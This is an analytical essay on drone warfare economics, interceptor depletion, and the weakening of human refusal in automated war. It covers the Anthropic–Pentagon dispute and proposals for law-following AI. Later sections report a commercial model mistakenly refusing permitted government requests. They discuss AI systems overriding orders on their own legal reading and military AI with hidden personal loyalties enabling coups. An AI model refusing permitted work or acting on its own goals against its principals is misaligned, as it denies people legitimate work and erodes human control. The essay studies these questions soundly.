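In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of low-cost uncrewed aircraft and boats within two years. Breaking Defense (2026) describes them as meant particularly for the Pacific, where China would have the advantage of numbers. By the deadline the program had reportedly delivered only hundreds. According to DroneXL (2026), the Pentagon moved the program to Special Operations Command in late 2025 after it struggled to meet its targets. It became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

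A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys simpler weapons, mainly FPV drones like those in Ukraine. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion over two years while the price fell from $5,000 to $2,300 each. By June 2026, the Pentagon expected fewer drones for slightly more money. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives a budget of $1.1 billion, a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and a target price of about $3,000. That works out to about $2,900 per drone under the first plan and up to $5,500 under the second, though the budget may include testing and other costs.

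Deliveries have also been slow. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after a first competition and plans to buy about 60,000 more after a second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The first winners had four and a half months to deliver, but after more than five months the program's public tracker showed 13,440 deliveries out of 22,320 orders (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so America's goal for the whole program equals about 16 days of Ukraine's planned purchases.

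For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon asked to raise DAWG's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Task & Purpose quotes an official who said the money would cover operations, training and upkeep as well as buying machines, so the request is closer to the cost of a force than to the price of its equipment.

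Congress has so far provided almost none of this. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. As of August, no congressional spending bill included that money (Washington Technology, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, 2026). In late November, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

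A draft Senate bill would add $3 billion for DAWG and $32 billion for additional interceptors, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The military's purchases for the Middle East also favor defense. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that one Pentagon office spent about $782 million on equipment for American forces there in 2026. The office delivered over 1,300 long-range attack drones, more than 100 sea drones and more than 24,000 systems for stopping drones, or about 18 defensive systems for each attack drone. At least for now, the United States is spending more on defending itself from cheap machines than on building its own machine force.

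### The people behind the machines

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* that human infantry will become obsolete because it is expensive. Soldiers cost more as a country grows richer, because they could earn more elsewhere and society values their lives more. Machines, meanwhile, keep getting cheaper.

American pay gives some idea of how much more a soldier costs than a drone. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) sets aside $56.1 billion for the pay, allowances, food, moves and pensions of active-duty Army soldiers. There are somewhat more than 450,000 of them, so each costs roughly $120,000 a year, before training, equipment and most health care. That would buy 24 drones at $5,000 each, or 40 at $3,000.

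But an attack drone can be used only once, which makes it more like ammunition than like a soldier, and a long war would use a great many. If American forces used 4.5 million FPV drones a year at the target price of $3,000 each, the drones would cost $13.5 billion, as much as a year's pay for about 110,000 soldiers. The army would still need pilots to fly them.

Larger drones last longer but need bigger crews. According to Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, the United States Air Force needs 210 people, including pilots, sensor operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers, to keep a group of four MQ-9 Reapers operating around the clock.

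At the Army's average, those 210 people would cost about $25 million a year, or nearly $2,900 for each hour of continuous coverage. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, gives an official operating cost of $737 an hour for the MQ-9 Reaper, compared with $22,397 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. The Reaper figure evidently leaves out most of the people. The U-2 also needs analysts and ground staff, so the Reaper may still be much cheaper, but by less than the difference between the hourly rates.

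Automation can also free people without making the force smaller. The Atlantic Council's example is the five-inch naval gun, which needed 15 to 27 sailors on an American destroyer in the Second World War and needs six today. A wartime Fletcher-class destroyer had a crew of 329, and its modern successor still has between 300 and 400 people aboard, because the Navy gave the freed sailors other work, such as missile defense and hunting submarines. The Atlantic Council concludes that savings on manpower will never materialize. Its two examples (the other is the Predator drone) are too few to support "never", but they show that a military may prefer a more capable ship to a cheaper one.

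More autonomy could shrink the Reaper's crew of 210, especially if one person could supervise dozens of drones at once, but the government would then have less control over what the drones did.

### Why cheap arms made armies larger

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that a new technology changes war most when it makes fighting less expensive and less politically damaging, because a state can then fight for longer. They say that greater speed, range or firepower has rarely brought a lasting advantage by itself.

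One of their examples is the rise of infantry in late medieval Europe. A knight's equipment in the mid-thirteenth century cost about £32, more than a foot archer earned in ten years. In the early fifteenth century, a bowman could buy a bow, arrows, a sword and light armor for £1 6s 8d. A ruler could equip 24 bowmen for the price of one knight's equipment. Rulers who could safely arm large numbers of their subjects, as England's could, put more men in the field.

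The comparison is rough because the two prices are about 150 years apart, and the price of a bow does not include the years of practice a good archer needed. But the example matters here because a ruler could use the savings from cheaper weapons to field a larger army, and could easily end up spending as much as before.

The costly defenses of sixteenth-century Italy have a modern parallel. Stronger cannon led Italian cities to build thick, angled fortifications, which made sieges longer and more expensive for the attacker but could also ruin the defender. Siena began building them in 1553 and had only half finished when its enemies invaded in 1554. It had no money left for a relief army or a fleet, and it lost its independence.

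Schneider and Macdonald also see a conflict between saving money and avoiding political trouble. A government that wants to protect its crews and choose its targets carefully needs drones with good sensors, secure links and remote pilots, which make them expensive. Cheaper drones have to operate more autonomously, which raises the risk of accidents and unintended escalation. The Reaper loosens the restraint that casualties place on war but is expensive, while a cheap autonomous drone loosens the fiscal restraint but is harder to control, so one machine is unlikely to do both well.

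They favor large numbers of cheap machines for a war between great powers. They suggest using these to exhaust the enemy's missile stocks rather than to replace fighter pilots. They also warn against spending much to make each machine hard to destroy, because it may become too valuable to lose and need protection itself.

### Interceptors in the Red Sea and the war with Iran

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in late 2023. In January 2025, the admiral in charge of the US Navy's surface ships said those ships had responded by firing 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 160 shells from five-inch guns and about 20 other missiles. An SM-2 cost roughly $2 million at the time and an SM-6 roughly $4 million, so the missiles of those two types alone cost about $560 million over 15 months.

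The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defense and could afford this, and the Houthis did not hit any American warships. The Navy also protected many merchant ships, but most container lines still sent theirs around Africa because the route was not safe enough for ordinary trade.

The war with Iran was much more demanding. The table gives approximate prices for the main weapons in such exchanges. The prices of the Patriot, SM-6 and THAAD interceptors come mostly from dividing the money in the 2027 budget request by the number of missiles, using the Congressional Research Service's figures, and may include costs besides the missile itself. The price of the Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, comes from Guessing Headlights' *CSIS Says US Burned Through 80% of THAAD Interceptor Missiles* and is less certain.

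| Weapon | Price each | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| American FPV drone | $3,000–5,000 | Attack at short range |
| Shahed-136 | $20,000–50,000 | Attack at long range |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | About $4 million | Stopping ballistic missiles and aircraft |
| SM-6 | About $8 million | Defending ships |
| THAAD | $13–15 million | Stopping ballistic missiles at high altitude |

The United States relied on Patriot and THAAD mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which cost much more than drones. Stars and Stripes (2026) quotes analysts at CSIS who say there are "no good alternatives" for that job. People often compare the price of a Patriot interceptor with that of a Shahed drone, which makes the defender pay around a hundred times as much as the attacker, but this comparison is misleading as a description of the whole war.

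According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States had about 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used about half of them in the first 39 days. By late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that only 759 to 827 remained. It put the stock of THAAD interceptors at 234 to 278, down from 452. These are outside estimates based on public information, and they have changed over time. In May, CSIS had put the prewar THAAD stock at about 400, as TWZ reported.

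These losses cost less than 1 percent of what the Pentagon received in the 2026 budget year. About 1,500 Patriots at $3.9 million each come to about $6 billion, and the THAADs add about $3 billion. But the losses included about two-thirds of the United States' best Patriot interceptors.

Replacing the interceptors takes years. The United States received 172 Patriot interceptors in the 2026 budget year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), and at that rate it would need almost nine years to replace 1,500. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, makes about 600 a year for all its customers and wants to make about 2,000 a year by the end of the decade, Fox News reports. Cronkite News (2026) cites an estimate that American forces fired 198 THAAD interceptors in the first 16 days, which is about two years of production. In May, before the fighting resumed, CSIS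 expected stocks to recover by 2029.

Even a large increase in missile production helps little once a war has begun. American forces fired about 30 Patriots a day in the first 39 days. If they had continued at that rate, the prewar stock would have lasted about 78 days. With 2,000 new missiles a year, all for the United States, it would have lasted about 95. To keep firing indefinitely, the country would need nearly 11,000 a year, which at $3.9 million each would cost about $43 billion, or around 4 percent of the defense budget. The United States could afford that, but manufacturers could not build that many missiles in time.

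The shortage did not stop the war from resuming. It may have changed how American forces fought, as CSIS warned that smaller stocks could force them to take more risks in choosing which missiles to intercept. It did affect other countries. In May, President Zelensky urgently asked President Trump for interceptors to protect Ukraine, but the war with Iran took priority. If a war with China had begun that summer, the United States would have entered it with a third of its usual Patriots. A shortage like that could make American leaders more cautious, but it could also embolden an opponent.

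### The price of one raid

Comparing the price of a drone with the price of an interceptor leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Suppose 20 Shaheds, at $35,000 each, attack a destroyer. The raid costs $700,000, and a new destroyer costs about $3.28 billion. Suppose also that each drone that gets through does $30 million of damage on average, and that an SM-6, at $8.3 million, stops its target 90% of the time.

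The destroyer could also carry cheap interceptor drones. By May 2026, competing makers were undercutting each other by thousands of dollars rather than millions, according to *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (Livingstone, 2026). If each interceptor costs $5,000 and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the crew sends three at every Shahed, about 6 percent of the Shaheds would get through. The last column shows the same raid on a warehouse, where each drone does only $1 million of damage.

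| Defender's choice | Cost of interceptors | Damage to the ship | Total for the ship | Total for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | $0 | $600 million | $600 million | $20 million |
| One SM-6 per drone | $166 million | $60 million | $226 million | $168 million |
| Three interceptor drones per drone | $0.3 million | $38 million | $39 million | $1.6 million |

The crew should fire the SM-6s if it has nothing else. The missiles cost more than 200 times as much as the raid, but firing them saves $374 million, not counting the lives of the roughly 300 people on board. An SM-6 is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $9.2 million of damage, or 0.3 percent of the ship's price. Using them to protect the warehouse would be a waste.

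This still overstates the case for the SM-6, because it assumes that the ship can easily get more. A destroyer of this type has at most 96 missile tubes, some of which hold other weapons, and it normally has to return to port to refill them. Five such raids would cost the attacker $3.5 million and take 100 SM-6s to stop. If the last missile on board could be used the next day to stop a ballistic missile that would do $500 million of damage, firing it at a drone that would do $30 million is a mistake. A missile's value depends on when the ship can get another, which its price does not show.

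The cheap interceptor drones cost the defender less than half what the raid costs the attacker, though their success rate is a guess. They cannot stop ballistic missiles, but if they work against slow drones, defenders can save their expensive missiles for the targets that need them. Noah Smith expects guns and lasers to make each shot even cheaper. The advantage that attackers with cheap weapons had in the Red Sea may therefore be temporary.

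If both sides can attack and defend cheaply, the winner may be whichever side can keep supplying the weapons to do both. Cheap defenses could make a war longer, because neither side would quickly run out of them, but they might also make surprise attacks less tempting.

### From budgets to factories

If rival great powers use what they save on each machine to buy more machines, the price of a single drone will not restrain them, and their budgets will not do so for some time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its proposed American defense budget at 3.22 percent of national income. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its income on defense. Frederick the Great had much less room to spend more, since the army already took two-thirds of his revenue.

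Factories and parts are likely to be the first real limit. The committee says that the fighting in 2026 exposed low stocks of munitions and too little industrial capacity, and that one-time payments will not fix this. Companies are reluctant to build a factory for a single year's order. Almost a year after Congress gave the Pentagon extra money in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The Pentagon has asked carmakers, including Ford and GM, to consider making weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft.

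Roblin thinks the delays in the Drone Dominance Program probably have a similar cause, a shortage of parts rather than of money or effort. The companies can assemble drones at prices close to those in Ukraine and Russia, but American law bars the military from using the Chinese parts that make those countries' drones so cheap. Motors, batteries, sensors, navigation systems and computer chips from other suppliers are scarce. One company, Neros, delivered its 2,400 drones by early July, and the Pentagon rewarded it with an order for 2,000 more. Eight of the 11 companies had still not finished their deliveries in late August. The Pentagon knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand, so the delay could be a temporary part of building a new industry.

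A limit on production works differently from a limit on money. Smith and Kant hoped that taxes would make citizens reluctant to support a war, but a shortage of motors doesn't burden voters. It therefore does little to stop a war from starting, especially if leaders expect to win with the weapons they already have. It matters more once the war has begun, because each side can fight intensely only until its stocks run down and must then slow to the pace of its factories. A government that expects this may try to win quickly, or attack the enemy's factories, which would make the war less limited.

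### If machines also make the machines

Full automation could weaken the limit on production as well. Today a company that wants to double its output has to find and train workers, and so do its suppliers. If robots did that work and also built more factories and robots, output could keep doubling until materials or energy ran short. An army could then replace its machines much faster than any army has replaced soldiers.

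The effect of factories that can copy themselves would depend on how quickly output doubled. The Pentagon's goal of 200,000 drones over two years is about 100,000 a year. If that annual output doubled every year, it would reach 3.2 million after five years, fewer than Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. If it doubled every six months, it would pass 100 million in the same period. No country has such factories, and how fast they could copy themselves is uncertain.

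Battery supply would probably not stop a country that already makes electric cars from building small drones in very large numbers. If each drone needed a 200 watt-hour battery, 100 million drones would need 20 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as the batteries in 300,000 electric cars, and China makes millions of those cars a year. Larger ground robots would need far more energy and metal, and complex interceptors would still need rocket motors and precise sensors. So automation might multiply the cheapest attackers long before it multiplied the best defenses.

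China has large advantages in this kind of production. It accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, compared with about 17 percent for the United States, and generates more than twice as much electricity. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. China also makes roughly 90 percent of the rare-earth magnets used in small electric motors. Noah Smith thinks it could make more drones than the rest of the world combined.

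China has already used this position. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. Ukraine and Russia also depend on Chinese parts, so Beijing has some influence over how long each can fight, without facing the same limit itself.

The United States is stronger in advanced chips, where it and its allies lead. Those chips matter for training AI and running automated factories, but an attack drone can steer itself with a much simpler processor. Many of the best chips also come from Taiwan, which would be at the center of the war American planners fear most. China is also vulnerable because it imports most of its oil and its coastal factories are within reach of American missiles.

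If production did become fully automatic, a small lead could become a large one within a few years. If two countries started with equal output, and one doubled its output every year while the other doubled every nine months, the faster country would produce about three times as much after five years. In Powell's model, a shift that large could give the slower country a reason to attack before the gap grew.

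## Who could refuse to fight: soldiers, AI companies and AI systems

If machines made up most of an army and ran most of the factories that supply it, its government would need very few people's cooperation to wage war. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, who can desert, mutiny or disobey. This restraint is separate from those of manpower and casualties, because soldiers may refuse to attack even when a ruler has plenty of them and does not care how many die.

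### What soldiers have refused to do

In October 1918 Germany had nearly lost the First World War, and its government was asking for an armistice. The German admirals planned one last attack on the British fleet without telling the chancellor. On the night of October 29, sailors on several battleships near Wilhelmshaven refused to sail, and some stokers put out the fires under the boilers. The admirals called off the attack and arrested hundreds of men. Protests against the arrests broke out in the port of Kiel and grew into a revolution. The Kaiser lost his throne on November 9, and Germany signed the armistice two days later.

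The sailors prevented a battle that might have killed thousands of people for nothing. But they had served for four years before they refused, and by then the army's commanders also thought the war was lost. The French mutinies also came late, in 1917. Soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused to attack, though most went on holding their trenches, and General Pétain switched to small, limited offensives. Refusal made the fighting less intense in both cases, but it had not stopped the war from starting. In August 1914 nearly every man Germany called up had reported for duty.

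Soldiers and police have often obeyed orders to kill civilians. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men let those who did not feel up to it stay out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów, in Poland. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen accepted at first. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and the troops went in under other officers. Refusal seems to work when many people refuse together, or when the ruler has nobody else to send.

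Soldiers also limit violence in less deliberate ways. Salinas (2024) points out in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that people freeze under fire, and that units usually surrender or withdraw long before they have lost the ability to fight. Salinas, an American Army officer who led soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, expects machines to fight until the last one is destroyed. But fear and anger also lead soldiers to commit crimes that nobody ordered. Machines that would never refuse an order to carry out a massacre might also never commit one without an order, so the risk of massacres would depend largely on who gave the orders.

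### Whether mass armies won people the vote

Some governments that needed mass armies gave ordinary people more rights. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and by 1909 nearly all men could vote for the lower house of parliament. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The same law barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years, which suggests that Parliament saw the vote partly as a reward for service.

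Other cases fit poorly with the idea that states give the vote to people they need as soldiers. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814 but had no elected national parliament until 1848. Russia introduced it in 1874, and its first elected parliament met in 1906, after a revolution. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

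Wars also often coincide with strikes, defeats and revolutions, so it is hard to tell which of these moved a government to act. The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and concluded that poorer people mostly won the vote by threatening unrest. This rival explanation still depends partly on soldiers, because unrest threatens a ruler much more when the troops might refuse to fire.

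The evidence about taxes is somewhat better. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) found that countries that mobilized mass armies for the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Many people thought that if the state conscripted the sons of the poor, it should also tax the rich more heavily.

None of this made war more limited. States that gave their citizens votes also gained armies of millions, and used them in the two most destructive wars in history. Losing mass armies might therefore harm people's rights more than it harms peace.

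### Rulers who need no soldiers

Several works from 2025 consider what would happen if rulers no longer needed people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people to help, or at least to stand aside. A leader whose military AI was loyal to him personally could seize power without them. He would not have to automate the whole army first, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

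In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower change. They compare a future state that gets its income from AI with states that depend on oil revenue. A government that does not need its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to educate or listen to them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions by then.

These arguments are mainly about rule at home. It takes further steps to reach any conclusion about war, as the table shows.

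| Step in the argument | What it concerns | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines put down protests that soldiers might have refused to fire on | Rule at home | Moderate, since soldiers have refused at times but usually obeyed |
| The ruler needs less from citizens and so grants them fewer rights | Rule at home | Suggestive, with many exceptions |
| A ruler who answers to nobody starts more wars | War abroad | Mixed, since democracies rarely fight each other but often fight other states |
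| Machines press on with attacks that soldiers would have abandoned | War abroad | Plausible, but nobody has yet fought with a machine army |

Kant's point about consent belongs to the third step. A ruler who no longer needed consent might not become more aggressive, since many dictators care mostly about staying in power. But machines that reliably follow orders might make some dictators more dangerous to their neighbors. Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armies and promote loyal officers over capable ones, which tends to make those armies fight badly. If the army were made up of machines that followed the ruler's orders, he could make it more capable without increasing the risk of a coup.

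Automation gradually weakens people's power to check a ruler by refusing to fight. Ukraine's robots still need thousands of operators and mechanics, any of whom could refuse to work. As fewer are needed, a ruler can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to armies can also refuse. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

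A more serious dispute in 2026 involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

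Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current AI too unreliable to power them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defense, and said the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

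The Pentagon thought a supplier should not add its own limits to those in the law. It also said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who would set the limits than about any particular weapon.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms for all the department's AI contracts |
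| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a "supply chain risk" |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
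| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

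The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, so the company can enforce its limits only through the contract. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

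In the Washington case, the court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the law depended on what the company did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered the point about remote access by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

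The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law applied to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same treatment. The dispute was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

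The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the change was nearly complete in September. It took about seven months to replace a product that Hegseth had said had "exquisite capabilities".

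Anthropic's refusal had no visible effect on any war. The United States attacked Iran the day after the ban, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep providing Claude at nominal cost so that American forces would not lose it during major combat. Anthropic had not objected to particular operations either. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a raid, which Bot Mutiny identifies as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic's two limits concerned how the government might use AI in any war and at home, so they could not affect whether it went to war or for how long.

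Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other companies have reason to hesitate before setting limits. A refusal by several companies at once would be harder to get around, just as the German admirals could not replace all their sailors. Employees of OpenAI and Google showed some sympathy for refusing when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers took the work.

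### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If people can no longer refuse, the machines might be designed to. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, makes the fullest case for this. It proposes that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should be loyal to the people they serve but refuse to commit crimes or violate the constitution for them. Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code. The paper argues that this is no longer necessary, because AI can now read laws and reason about them.

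Soldiers already work under a similar rule. American military law requires them to presume an order is lawful and to refuse it only if it is obviously illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI system could follow the same standard. It would then rarely interfere with ordinary fighting, but it would block some of the worst crimes more reliably than the men at Józefów did.

An AI system with the same duties to refuse as soldiers would probably not stop a government from starting a war. It would mainly limit the war's intensity. Soldiers have a duty to refuse certain acts within a war, but no recognized right to refuse the war itself. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal. The judge at his court-martial held that the court could not decide that question, although the trial ended in a mistrial for other reasons.

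It is also unclear whose reading of the law the AI would follow. During the American boat strikes in the Caribbean, an AI that accepted the government lawyers' view would have carried on, while one that applied the War Powers Resolution's disputed 60-day limit for itself might have stopped in November 2025. Deferring to the lawyers would let the government authorize almost anything by writing a memo, but relying on the AI's own reading would let a machine decide a constitutional dispute. As a compromise, the AI could stop in doubtful cases until a named official signs a written order, which would at least leave someone to hold responsible.

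Whoever controls the model could also train the refusals out of it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change, but a government would have far more money and expertise. According to Vincent, the Pentagon already uses frontier models tuned for military work.

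Removing a refusal can be reasonable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and nobody suggested that the agency had done anything wrong. An army would need to correct such mistakes too, since a mistaken refusal in battle could kill its own soldiers. It is hard to allow this without also letting a president remove the refusals that protect everyone else. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that no single person be able to change a military system's loyalties, and that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. A determined ruler could dismiss the auditors, but that would take time and other people would notice.

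A rival might not build such limits into its own machines. An enemy that knew the rules could exploit them, such as by placing launchers beside hospitals or feeding the system false evidence that a target was civilian. Each side would also find it hard to check the other's software. These problems are much smaller for limits on the use of force at home. A machine that refuses to fire on its own country's protesters, or to help a general overthrow the government, gives a foreign enemy almost no advantage. An elected government also has a selfish reason to want such a machine, because it might be the target of a coup. AI refusals are therefore more likely to replace soldiers' disobedience at home than in wars abroad, though a ruler planning to seize power would not want them.

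### Whether a company or a machine should have a veto

Trump and Hegseth objected to Anthropic's terms on democratic grounds. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters have no say in who runs an AI company, whereas they can remove a president, and a company with the power to block an unjust war can also use it to block a necessary one.

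In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. A commander needs to know before an operation what the equipment will do.

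Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the military, and he distinguished between ruling out broad uses in advance and interfering in particular operations. But according to the court record, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for authorization in real time. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer contradicted Amodei's distinction, because it would have given Anthropic a veto over particular operations. It would also have been impractical, since a commander under missile attack could not wait for a phone call.

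The objection is much weaker when a company declines to sell something. The government can buy from someone else, as it did in this case, and the refusal doesn't surprise a commander in the middle of a battle. The objection would be stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, because refusing to sell would then come close to deciding policy.

It applies differently to AI that follows the law, because elected legislators write the law. A system that enforced the War Powers Resolution would shift power from the president to Congress, which voters also elect. The risk is that the system would misread the law or act on goals of its own, which would be a loss of control rather than a constitutional check. Congress could also settle the original dispute without giving any company or machine a veto. If it banned certain autonomous weapons by statute, "all lawful uses" would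 exclude them, whichever company supplied the model.

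## Nuclear weapons, hacking and faulty advice: dangers that remain when machines do the fighting

Even if no soldier, company or AI system could refuse to fight, two nuclear powers would still have a strong reason to avoid a major war, because each could destroy the other's cities. Missiles can reach those cities without first defeating an army, so replacing soldiers with robots does not protect the people who live there.

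### Why nuclear weapons allow small wars

A threat to destroy cities is easy to believe only when a country's survival is at stake. No government would invite its own destruction over a few lost drones, and its rival knows this. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter large wars while making small ones seem safe. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Kargil War of 1999 as the only direct conflict between nuclear-armed states large enough to meet a standard definition of war. Pakistan had sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept their presence. India drove most of them out but kept its aircraft and soldiers on its side of the dividing line. Nuclear weapons did not prevent this war and may have encouraged Pakistan to start it, but they probably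 limited India's aims and the intensity of the fighting.

India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025, and this time both sent large numbers of drones. India said that Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in a single night. The fighting ended quickly, but Indian missiles hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, targets India had avoided in 1999. One short conflict cannot show whether the drones made either government bolder.

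Fearon's model, which measures the cost of war against the value of whatever is in dispute, helps to show when nuclear risk would replace the costs that machines remove. Suppose a border clash costs each side 0.2 of the border's value when soldiers fight it and 0.02 when machines do, and that nuclear war would cost 20 times the border's value. If the clash has a 0.9 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, that risk adds 0.18 and brings the total back to 0.2. If leaders think the chance is only 0.05 percent, the risk adds 0.01 and hardly restrains them. The mild reactions to lost drones in Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that leaders might well think a clash between machines is safe.

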